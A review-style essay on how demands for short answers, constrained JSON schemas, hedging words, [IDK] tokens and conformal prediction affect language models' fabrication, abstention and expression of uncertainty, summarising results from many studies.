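Keeping the written reasoning short helped the large models greatly and hurt the small ones slightly. Both groups did worse with no written reasoning than with short reasoning.

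The reversal in the title occurred on two of the five tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small models went from 13.1 points ahead of the large ones to 7.7 points behind. On science and mathematics questions from the MMLU exam, they went from 27.3 points ahead to 15.9 behind. These two tests contributed only 24 of the 115 problems. On two other tests, the small models kept a reduced lead. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, their lead grew slightly, from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim's explanation is that these questions require a model to combine several sentences of the passage, and the extra words help it do so.

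The study's design probably exaggerates the benefit. Hakim chose the problems because large models had done badly on them, so almost any change of prompt might have helped. The four large models were also unusually prone to the problem, and Hakim calls the resulting reduction in the gap an upper bound. Two of the four, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, fall below the study's threshold for a large model.

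The brief prompts also changed more than the length of the replies. For multiple-choice questions, the control prompt contained only the question and the word "Answer:", while the brief prompt also asked for a letter. The scoring program marked a reply wrong if it could not find an answer in a form it recognized, and it could not credit an answer cut off by the 512-token cap. Some of the gain may therefore come from replies that were easier to score. A manual check of 200 random responses found that the program extracted 98.5 percent of answers correctly, but errors may be more common on problems selected because large models seemed to fail them.

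Hakim did not test the prompts asking for brevity on the other 1,370 problems. A gain of 26 points on 7.7 percent of the problems raises accuracy on the whole set by about 2 points. A drop of a little over 2 points in the large models' accuracy on the remaining problems would cancel that gain. The result is a reason to try shorter reasoning on a particular task, but it does not establish that large models are generally more accurate when they write less.

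### Summaries that lose their limits

A summary can also mislead by leaving out the conditions under which a finding holds. One clinical trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, compared with a placebo. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

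Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often this happens. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models and looked for three kinds of broadening:

- a statement about specific or counted cases becomes a general one, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- a result in the past tense moves to the present;
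- a description becomes a recommendation.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. With a plain request for a summary, the number rose to 89 for Llama 3.3 70B, 65 for GPT-4o, 46 for DeepSeek and 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A broad conclusion can still be true. Many contained hedges such as "suggests" or "may", so a summary can keep a hedge and still lose the limits of the finding.

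Peters and Chin-Yee did not vary the length of the summaries, so their study cannot show that shortening causes the problem. Their evidence also points to additional causes, because a study can evidently be condensed without broadening its conclusions. Medical experts had summarized 100 of the articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles themselves. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts' summaries.

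Some of the changes also save no space. DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a summary of a study on weight-loss surgery, and a recommendation can be longer than the finding it replaces. The most common change, from a quantified statement to a general one, often saves words. But a prompt that told models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, even though it did not ask for a different length. The number of DeepSeek summaries with a broad conclusion rose from 46 to 87 in 100, though for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it fell from 31 to 24.

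*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, the study of Japanese medical videos, comes closer to measuring what shortening removes, but its result depended on the setup. In a version that used retrieved documents, hedges became less frequent overall, but the frequency of formal hedges did not change significantly. The study does not show whether a stricter length limit would remove more hedges.

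### Can one explanation account for these results?

A tight length limit reduces the number of claims that can be wrong, but it also leaves less room to correct a false premise or keep a qualification. This would explain why brevity helps in some tests and hurts in others. But part of the apparent conflict comes from how the tests are scored. The last column of the table gives the score for replying "I don't know" every time.

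| Study | What the score measures | Effect of brevity | Score for always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Jeune and colleagues | Resistance to misinformation | Significantly lower for 11 of 17 models | 100% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Precision per claim | 94.5% at 100 words, 90.5% at about 500 | None, because there are no claims |
| Hakim | Accuracy on selected problems | Large models rose from 40.2% to 66.5% | 0% |
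| Peters and Chin-Yee | Breadth of conclusions | Not tested | Not applicable |

The biographies support the idea that a short limit prevents errors. At 100 words, GPT-4o made fewer claims, and a larger share of them were right. Hakim's results concern errors in the working, which a reader of a short reply might never see. They do not bear on whether a short limit prevents errors by reducing the number of claims, because each problem required one final answer at every length.

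The evidence that short answers leave too little room for necessary content is weaker. Le Jeune and colleagues found that models resisted false premises less often when asked to be brief, but a correction of a few words would have fit and passed the test. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan also found that models often leave part of a word limit unused. The study of scientific summaries did not vary length, so it cannot show whether brevity leaves too little room for qualifications.

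A modified explanation fits the results better, which is that a request for brevity changes what a model prioritizes. In a biography, the model keeps the facts it is most likely to get right and drops the doubtful ones, which improves precision. When a question rests on a false premise, the model answers directly and omits the objection. This remains a conjecture, and it applies only to requests for brevity. A hard stop or a required field can make a correction impossible even if the model would otherwise have included one.

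An experiment could test whether demands for short answers make models less reliable by leaving too little room or by changing their priorities. Researchers would ask the same models ordinary questions and questions with false premises, limiting every answer to ten words. Half of the prompts would also tell the model to point out a false premise or say "I don't know" where appropriate. If this instruction restored resistance to misinformation at the same length, lack of room could not be the main cause.

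The experiment would need to count right answers, wrong answers, corrections and abstentions separately. The added sentence might also make models decline ordinary questions they could have answered correctly, as permission to abstain did in tests by Zong and colleagues.

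## What happens when the answer format has no place for "I don't know"?

A model asked to be brief can still reply "I don't know", but a model filling in a form may not have that option. If a required field accepts only "positive", "negative" or "mixed", the model has to pick one of them to produce valid output, even though "unknown" would be just as short. Programs that call language models often require this kind of structured output, usually in JSON, a text format made of named fields. A schema defines the fields, marks which are required, and may limit a field to a fixed list of values.

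Developers can request the format in the prompt or enforce it while the model writes. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide for developers, describes an enforced version in which the model never omits a required field or returns a value outside the allowed list. Software can detect when the model refuses on safety grounds, but the guide describes no similar signal for when the model doesn't know the answer. A developer in the forum thread *API rejects valid JSON schema* quotes a rule from OpenAI's documentation that every field must be required, though developers can let a field hold "null", the JSON value for nothing. The model can therefore abstain within the format only if the developer has included a way to do so.

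### How constrained decoding works

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Constrained decoding uses a grammar, a set of formal rules for valid outputs, to find the tokens that could still lead to a valid output. It masks all the others by setting their raw scores to minus infinity, in the definition given in *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, write the new probability of an allowed token a as

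q(a) = π(a)/α,

where π(a) is its original probability and α, the feasible mass, is the total original probability of all allowed tokens.

Suppose a form asks for the season of Adam Kalai's birthday, and each possible answer is a single token. The original probabilities in this table are invented.

| Next token | No mask | Only the four seasons allowed | "Unknown" also allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
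| unknown | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| autumn | 12% | 60% | 12% |
| summer | 4% | 20% | 4% |
| spring | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| winter | 2% | 10% | 2% |

With only the seasons allowed, α is 0.20, so every season's probability is multiplied by five. A model that would have abstained four times out of five now writes "autumn", and software that reads the rescaled probability gets 60 percent, which passes Chow's threshold of 50 percent at an error penalty of 1. The 60 percent may be a fair estimate of the chance of autumn. But a model that had put 60 percent on "autumn" and nothing on "unknown" would produce the same figures, so the output no longer shows that the first model would usually have abstained.

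Adding "unknown" to the list solves the problem here only because the model already favored that exact word. If 79 of the 80 points had been on "I", the start of "I don't know", and one on "unknown", the mask would have removed those 79. "Unknown" would have ended up with about 5 percent (1/21) and "autumn" with 57 percent.

The mask can also cause errors on questions the model can answer. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x and put the answer in a JSON field, with no room for working. Under this constraint it wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When the model first wrote an unconstrained draft, it gave the correct answer, 14.

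On average, though, enforcing a format lowers accuracy only slightly when questions have answers. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that asking six open-weight models for a structured format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. The request barely affected accuracy in three newer commercial models. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), enforcing a schema changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 points in three models. Enforcement also prevents malformed output. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), it raised the share of valid output from between 79 and 93 percent to 100 percent in all five small models. None of these results concerns questions for which the right response is to abstain.

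### Forms that ask for missing information

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested thirteen models on questions that the input could not answer. In the main test, each model saw a social media post with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, and had to describe how people had reacted. The models answered in one of three formats:

- two to four sentences of prose;
- a JSON schema with an escape, meaning a value that stands for no answer ("insufficient_evidence" in closed lists and null elsewhere);
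- a JSON schema with no escape, which required a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quote.

Any specific claim about the reaction counted as a fabrication. Usman proposes two metrics. The Coerced Fabrication Rate is the share of outputs that contain fabrications when the schema has no escape option. The Escape Utilization Rate is 100 percent minus the fabrication rate when the schema has one. The table gives the fabrication rate in each format.

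| Model | Prose | JSON with escape | JSON without escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
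| Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 2B (each) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect of the format most clearly. It declined to describe the reaction in 39 of 40 prose trials and used the escape in all 40 trials that offered one. When the schema had no escape, it made up a reaction every time. Usman requested the schema in this test but did not enforce it, so no mask prevented GPT-5.5 from refusing. The request alone changed the output, as in *The Format Tax*.

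For most of the other models, the format can't be the main cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and eight of the nine open-weight models already fabricated in at least 82 percent of prose trials, so the schema couldn't have made them much worse. The escape option also helped one open-weight model somewhat. Gemma 4 26B fabricated in 60 percent of trials with it, compared with 88 percent in prose.

Usman then enforced the schema on five open-weight models. With an escape allowed in every field, all five still fabricated in every trial. In 200 trials they never used the escape for the sentiment, the themes or the quote. They used it 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy, when the other fields already held invented answers. Usman concludes that the models avoid the escape where using it would mean giving no answer. A simpler explanation is that the models gave the escape a low probability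 in those fields, since the same models fabricated in 82 to 100 percent of prose trials.

A second set of tests used support tickets for untranscribed calls. When the sentiment field was a closed list with no escape option, GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment in all 20 trials, for example "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket from a customer who had called three times before. It never invented a quote, and wrote "no quote available" in the quote field, which accepted any text. "Frustrated" is a reasonable guess from the ticket, but the model could not mark it as a guess in a closed list.

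A model can also abstain by breaking the format. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in all 40 trials with the social media posts, explaining in prose why it could not fill in the form, and Opus 4.8 did so in 39 of 53. A program that expects JSON may treat such a reply as a crash, a problem Usman calls the "refusal tax". Enforced decoding would have made these replies impossible, so the two models' low fabrication rates may not hold under that constraint. On the tickets, Opus instead returned valid JSON of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. Software could read that reply only if its developer had planned for it.

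When the schema gave models no way to abstain, adding an instruction not to infer sentiment had no effect on four of the six models, including GPT-5.5. It did stop Phi-4 from fabricating. Each model was tested in ten trials.

*PhantomFill* is a single-author paper with 40 to 53 trials per model and format for the posts and 20 for the tickets. Forty fabrications in 40 trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 91 percent. Another language model judged the prose, while a program scored the JSON, so the columns are not perfectly comparable. Sonnet 4.6 invented reactions to the posts in 90 percent of trials without an escape but never invented anything about the customers, so a rate from one kind of form is little help in predicting the rate on another.

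### Separating the hard stop from the grammar

Similar problems arise when a model has to choose a tool (another program, such as a weather service) or decide that none is suitable. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) restricted models' answers to a list of tool names plus "None". When no tool suited the request, this restriction lowered Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy from 83.6 to 60.9 percent but raised Llama 3.2 3B's from 43.6 to 72.3 percent.

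A grammar restricts which tokens a model can write and also determines where the output ends, and a simple before-and-after comparison mixes the two effects. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, separated them by giving the same prompts to three sizes of the model Qwen3 under three conditions:

- free output of up to 256 tokens;
- free output with a hard stop at the first line break;
- the same hard stop plus a grammar that allowed only ten tool names and "None".

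The test, in English and Korean, used 200 requests with no suitable tool listed and 200 with one. The first three columns of figures show the change in abstention accuracy, which is the share of requests with no suitable tool on which the model abstained. The last column shows the combined effect on choosing the right tool when there was one. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model and language | Hard stop | Adding the grammar | Both | Both, tool choice |
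|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| 4B, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +62.7 |

For the smallest model in Korean, the hard stop lowered abstention accuracy by 20.0 points and the grammar restored 19.5, so a before-and-after comparison would have shown almost no change. At 4 billion parameters, the hard stop barely lowered abstention accuracy in either language.

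The grammar helped mostly by making the output readable. Across all the models and both languages, it turned 698 wrong responses into correct abstentions, and 545 of these had contained no readable answer before. None of the 698 had been a correct abstention that the scoring rule rejected, so the grammar was not uncovering decisions that the model had already expressed. The grammar also improved tool choice in all six cases compared with the hard stop alone, whereas a model that had only begun to answer "None" more often would have become worse at choosing tools.

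A forced "None" is also weak evidence of good judgment, because every prompt without a suitable tool included two worked examples answered "None", and no other prompt did. When no tool was suitable, the two smaller models named one 17 to 24 points more often with the hard stop and grammar together than with free output.

Whether the format is worth enforcing therefore depends on how often requests need no tool. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the 1.7B model's gain in tool choice in English outweighs its loss in abstention only when fewer than about 30 percent of requests need no tool. For the 4B model in English, the threshold is 87 percent. But most of the 4B model's gain came from the hard stop, because its free answers often named several tools, which Lee scored as wrong.

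This study also has a single author and covers one family of small models. Lee sent the prompts as plain text for the model to continue, although these models are meant to be used in a chat format. Without the grammar, 9 to 65 percent of the plain-text outputs were unreadable, compared with at most 1.8 percent in the chat format, so an ordinary chat application would have much less to repair. But the mask could do more damage there. Models tended to begin by repeating "tool:" from the prompt, so a median of 85 to 100 percent of the first token's probability was on tokens that the grammar would forbid. Lee did not test the grammar in the chat format.

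### What works, and for which models?

Every closed field should include an escape value, which takes no more space than an ordinary value. Adding one eliminated GPT-5.5's fabrications on both the posts and the tickets. It is not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or the open-weight models in *PhantomFill*, which still fabricated in 60 to 100 percent of trials with the posts.

An escape option also works better when the other options are obviously wrong. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested three decision models, which return a probability for each listed choice instead of writing text. When the choices were unrelated to the question, the models picked "none of the above" in 93 to 100 percent of cases. When the question was which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case violated, and none of the listed articles was correct, they picked "none of the above"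 in only 7 percent (Liquid d1), 17 percent (GPT-6 Luna Decisions) and 37 percent (Jev) of cases. Without that option, their average confidence in a wrong article was 83 to 87 percent.

The prompt should also state that all the listed values may be wrong. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions and allowed models to abstain. Even with such a statement, models chose a wrong option in 9.9 to 52.2 percent of cases, including 11.6 percent for GPT-5 and 20.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. But the statement did reduce errors. On questions that Gemini 3.0 Flash had consistently answered correctly with the full list, it chose a wrong option 31.2 percent of the time when the prompt gave only the scoring rule, and 9.1 percent when the prompt also included the statement.

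Changing the announced penalty made little difference, but this was a weak test because the penalties were small. A right answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost between 0.5 and 2, so guessing was worthwhile at any confidence above 11 percent with the smallest penalty and above 33 percent with the largest.

Developers should test an escape option on answerable questions too, because it can cause needless abstentions. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), Ling, Liu and colleagues added "Unknown" to true-or-false questions about whether a conclusion follows from given statements. Accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 points across three models. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had a similar effect, so the extra option itself seems to increase abstention. Adding "Unknown" to questions with four options had little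 effect.

When the researchers removed the option to abstain, the models correctly answered about 66 percent of the questions they had skipped. By Chow's rule, those questions were worth answering only if the error penalty was below about 1.9.

If a model ignores the escape, letting it draft an answer in free text before filling in the form might help. Reddy and colleagues found that drafting first raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 15.2 to 39.0 percent, though they did not test abstention. The draft uses extra tokens, and the form still needs an escape to record an abstention. Drafting would probably not help Sonnet 4.6 or most of the open-weight models with questions like Usman's, since they also made up reactions in prose. For those models, a more promising approach is to check separately, before filling in the form, whether the input contains the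 requested information.

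## How few words can express uncertainty?

A model can mark an answer as doubtful with one extra word or token, provided the reader knows how to interpret it. A mark this short can convey at most how strong the doubt is. Explaining the reason for the doubt usually takes a phrase.

The table shows five compact forms applied to the birthday example, where the bare answer "15 June" takes two tokens. Each word, number and punctuation mark counts as one token, though counts from real tokenizers may differ by a token or two.

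| Form | Example | Tokens | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hedging word | "Probably 15 June" | 3 | Roughly what probability "probably" stands for |
| Percentage | "15 June, 70%" | 5 | That 70% is the chance of the date being right |
| Fixed code | "15 June D" | 3 | That D means 60 to 80 percent |
| Special token | "15 June [IDK]" | 3 | Nothing, if software reads the token and acts on it |
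| Short abstention | "Unsure" or "I don't know" | 1 or 3 | Nothing |

The full hedge "Possibly 15 June, but I am not sure" takes nine tokens by the same count. A code in a named JSON field takes several more tokens than a bare code, because the field name and punctuation also use tokens.

### How much a confidence level can convey

A single token can express any of five confidence levels. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information, so the level carries at most about 2.3 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 16.6. However, the reader must know the scale to understand a label such as "D".

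Confidence levels carry less information if the model uses them unevenly. If 90 percent of answers get the highest of five levels and the rest are split equally among the other four, a level carries only about 0.7 bits on average. Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 for nearly all its answers on one set of questions, so its stated confidence would convey even less.

The boundaries between levels also matter. With an error penalty of 3, Chow's rule sets the confidence threshold at 75 percent, which falls inside level D, so a reader who sees D can't tell whether to rely on the answer. A designer who knows the penalty can put a boundary at 75 percent. If all readers face the same penalty, two levels are enough.

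With one more token, a second code could distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence. But a reader who wants to resolve the conflict needs to know which sources disagree and about what, and no short, fixed list of codes can cover that.

### Abstaining in one token

A short abstention takes the fewest tokens because it replaces the answer. Software can also easily recognize it. Nguyen and colleagues collected the first tokens of abstentions from ten models, and their list had only 17 entries. In the few cases where the first token was misleading, the model had usually begun to answer and then abstained.

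*FinCutBench* (2026) tested models on 1,800 multiple-choice financial questions covering January to September 2026, with and without an "I don't know" option. GPT-6 Astra got 53.8 percent right when it had to choose an answer. With the option, it abstained on 96.4 percent of the questions and got 98.4 percent of the rest right. GPT-5.6 Sol abstained on 87.4 percent and got 75.6 percent of the rest right.

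GPT-6 Astra avoided almost every mistake by abstaining, but it also withheld many right answers, some of which would have been lucky guesses. The option to abstain improved its net score only if the error penalty was above about 1.1. If each answer had carried a code for its confidence level, readers with a lower penalty could have used the doubtful answers.

### The [IDK] token

Developers can also add a new token to a model's vocabulary and train the model to use it when unsure. In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) did this with a token called [IDK]. They continued training existing models on ordinary text, so they needed no labelled questions.

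In ordinary training, the target for the next token puts all the probability on the token that actually comes next. Cohen and colleagues changed the target whenever the model's top choice was wrong. They gave a share u of the target to [IDK] and left 1 − u on the correct token, with

u = ½ × (1 − p(correct)/p(top)),

where p(correct) is the model's probability for the correct token and p(top) is its probability for its top choice. Suppose a model completing "Paris is the capital of" gives "Germany" 60 percent and "France" 30 percent. Then u is 0.25, and the target becomes 75 percent "France" and 25 percent [IDK]. If the model gives "France" only 6 percent, the share for [IDK] rises to 45 percent. "Germany" gets nothing in either case, so training moves probability from the wrong token to both the correct one and [IDK].

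When the top choice is right, u is 0 and an extra penalty discourages the model from putting any probability on [IDK]. The factor of ½ keeps [IDK]'s share of the target below the correct token's share. Without the penalty and the factor of ½, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on [IDK] everywhere.

The largest model in the experiments was Mistral 7B, which the researchers trained on about a billion tokens. They then had it complete factual sentences based on two sets of questions. The table converts their results into coverage and selective risk.

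| Method | TriviaQA: coverage / selective risk | PopQA: coverage / selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% / 48.0% | 100% / 64.5% |
| Threshold on first-token probability | 58% / 29.6% | 32% / 35.4% |
| Agreement in meaning among several samples | 77% / 31.5% | 30% / 31.3% |
| [IDK] training | 72% / 27.5% | 26% / 21.9% |

On TriviaQA, the trained model gave as many right answers as before and less than half as many wrong ones. On PopQA, it lost 15 right answers per 100 questions but avoided 59 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses more than about 0.26. Extra training on the same text without [IDK] hardly changed the results, so new knowledge does not explain the gain. The advantage over sampling is modest on TriviaQA, but [IDK] needs only one pass through the model.

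The method failed on the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters. Their initial probability for the new [IDK] token was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made training unstable. In a manual review of 200 incorrect outputs from Mistral 7B trained with the method, 68.5 percent were the same wrong answer that the original model gave. All of these tests used older models. For summaries, the researchers ignored [IDK] because it was likely to appear somewhere in a long text.

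A follow-up, *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025), found that [IDK] training also made it easier to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. After the training, this signal peaked in earlier layers.

More recent work adds the token after the answer as a hedge instead of replacing the answer with it. In *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026), researchers asked a 3-billion-parameter Llama model each training question five times. If it never answered a question correctly, they added the token after the correct answer in the training data. They also gave more weight to questions that the model often got right. The trained model might reply "Glasgow, Scotland" followed by the token. An operator can then show the answer, hide it or switch the token off.

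On HaluEval, a set of general questions, the model put the token after 11 percent of its right answers and about 56 percent of its wrong ones (calculated from the reported figures). Withholding the marked answers would lower the error rate among the answers given from 70 to 54 percent, with 57 percent of questions answered. On science questions, the model marked only about 22 percent of its wrong answers. Accuracy before withholding was 0.1 to 1.9 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

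Putting the token after the answer worked better than putting it first or using it alone. When the token comes first, the model must choose it before producing the answer. When the token comes last, software must read it before any hard stop removes it.

### How readers interpret hedges

A hedging word is short because it leaves the reader to supply a probability, and readers supply different ones. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, ran into this problem in 1951, when an intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Kent asked the colleagues who had worked on the estimate what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

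In a 1964 essay, Kent proposed that "probable" should mean about 75 percent, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" about 93 percent, give or take 6. Later scales use other figures. US intelligence standards issued in 2015 define "likely" as 55 to 80 percent, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines it as at least 66 percent. A claim with a probability of 60 percent is therefore "likely" in an intelligence report but not in a climate report.

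Most chatbot users have no such scale in front of them. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to interpret hedged answers written by GPT-5 mini. For each answer, seven to ten people gave the lowest and highest confidence the wording might express. The average range was 23 points in English and 29 in Hindi, so even a single reader typically took a hedge to cover more than one of five equal levels.

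Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest hedges than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers read less into the strongest. Some of this difference may arise because GPT-5 mini wrote different phrases in each language. The study probably understates disagreement, since the researchers removed annotators whose ranges were far from the intended level.

A percentage is safer than a single hedging word when readers might interpret the word differently, but only if the model's number is accurate. The percentage uses two more tokens than the word.

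### How hedges and refusals affect trust

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a language model and their reliance on it. Lower reliance helps only when the hedged answer is wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, misplaced hedges led people to reject correct information.

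Nahar and colleagues studied refusals for lack of information, which count as abstentions here. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions with prepared answers, some right and some wrong. Depending on the group, zero, two or four of the replies were refusals. Some groups saw only "I'm unable to answer that question" or a near-identical sentence, while others also saw a reason, either a lack of relevant information or conflicting information.

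People were most satisfied with right answers, then wrong answers, then refusals. Right and wrong answers averaged about 1.9 points more than refusals on a five-point scale. People rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones, so failing to notice errors does not fully explain why they preferred wrong answers to refusals.

With two refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. The reasons added five or seven words, such as "as I found conflicting information", which would use at least half of a ten-word limit. They were also generic and did not name the conflicting sources, so a more specific reason might have helped more.

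Participants rated the answers from a system that refused some questions as no more accurate than those from a system that never refused. Refusals also didn't significantly change their overall rating of the system. But the participants hadn't chosen the questions and lost nothing by accepting a wrong answer, so people who must act on a reply may value refusals more.

### Do hedges match the model's own confidence?

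A hedge is faithful if it sounds about as sure as the model is. Unlike calibration, faithfulness does not depend on whether the answer is right. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) measures faithfulness as the gap between how decisively a model makes a claim and how often its other answers to the same question don't contradict it. An unhedged "15 June" is unfaithful if the model's next two answers are other dates. A model that gives the same wrong date every time can sound certain and still be faithful.

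*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested whether each model at least uses a given hedge to express the same level of confidence each time. The researchers told 13 models to answer succinctly, with at most one hedge per sentence. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence when it used that hedge, then used the average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

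For GPT-5, these predictions had a mean error of 11 percentage points within one set of questions, and 26 points when the average came from a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, with errors of 8 and 12 points, but partly because its confidence hardly differed from one hedge to another.

Most models seemed to rank their hedges in much the same order across sets of questions largely because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. Excluding those sentences lowered the average rank correlation from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, where 1 would mean an identical order. For these models, the presence of a hedge is informative, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" adds little. In practice, such a hedge may carry less than one bit of information, compared with the 2.3 bits available from five levels.

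Numbers don't necessarily convey confidence better than words. Terranova and colleagues compared four signals on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers, hedging words and, last, confidence stated as a number. For a closed question, a developer with access to token probabilities can therefore use software to calculate the confidence level and attach the code, without the model generating any extra tokens.

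Training can make hedges more faithful. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) scored faithfulness from 0 to 1 across ten sets of questions. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with a prompt designed to improve faithfulness.

The researchers then trained smaller models in two stages. They first rewarded a model for accuracy, calibration, and giving each sentence a confidence number that matched the consistency of its answers. Among outputs whose numbers matched better than average, training gave more weight to those where the model had correctly judged how well they matched. A separate model then replaced the numbers with suitable hedges.

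This raised the score from 0.60 to 0.82 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3 8B, without lowering accuracy. The extra weighting was essential for Qwen, whose score for the numbers was 0.51 without it and 0.83 with it. For Llama, the weighting raised the score from 0.77 to 0.84, but the model's own confidence matched correctness somewhat less well.

The two-stage design suits short answers. Once a model produces a reliable number, software can turn it into one word from a fixed scale, a code or an abstention, depending on how much room there is.

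### What an instruction to hedge can cost

The simplest approach is to tell a model to hedge, but this can make its answers less complete. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) told models to avoid definitive claims and use words such as "may", "might" or "evidence suggests" when answering 40 requests for explanations, comparisons and advice. GPT-4o compared each reply with one written without the instruction and rated both from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness.

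The average rating fell by 26.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.8 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B, though these figures do not measure the share of facts lost. GPT-4o chose the reply generated without the instruction in 95 percent of comparisons for Llama and in all of them for Qwen.

Human raters confirmed that replies lost content when the researchers banned particular words or punctuation marks, but the raters did not judge the hedged replies. An instruction to skip opening phrases such as "Certainly!" also lowered Qwen's rating, by 40.4 percent, so part of the loss may come from any added constraint on style rather than from hedging itself.

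Both models are small and from 2024, and the requests called for long answers, whereas a two-word date has no supporting detail to lose. The instruction also told the models to hedge every claim, whether or not they were unsure, so a hedge would not show which claims were doubtful. An instruction to hedge only doubtful claims might do less harm.

Adding the hedges after the model has drafted its answer may also reduce the loss. When the researchers banned commas or the word "the", Llama's replies shrank to 49 percent of their usual length, but only to 96 percent when it wrote freely first and then revised the text to obey the ban. Revising raised Qwen's replies from 13 to 59 percent of their usual length. The researchers did not test this with hedging. A second pass also uses more tokens, though the user needs to see only the final version.

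## What can conformal methods guarantee for short text?

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold on a confidence score, with a stated error rate. The score doesn't have to be calibrated. A poor score still yields a valid threshold, but the system then has to abstain more, delete more text or list more alternatives. If a developer shortens the output after setting the threshold, only some of the guarantees still hold.

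### Split conformal prediction

In split conformal prediction, the most common version, a developer sets aside questions with known answers that played no part in building the model or the score. Suppose a form field should list the likely seasons of a person's birthday, and the list may omit the right season for at most 10 percent of people. The developer has 99 people with known birthdays, called the calibration set, and proceeds in three steps:

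1. For each of the 99 people, get the model's probability for every season. The person's score is 1 minus the probability of the right season, so a high score means that the model did badly.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration examples and α is the target error rate. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Say it is 0.85.
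3. For a new person, list every season whose score would be at most 0.85, which means every season with a probability of at least 15 percent.

If the model gives autumn 60 percent, summer 20 percent, and spring and winter 10 percent each, the field reads "autumn or summer".

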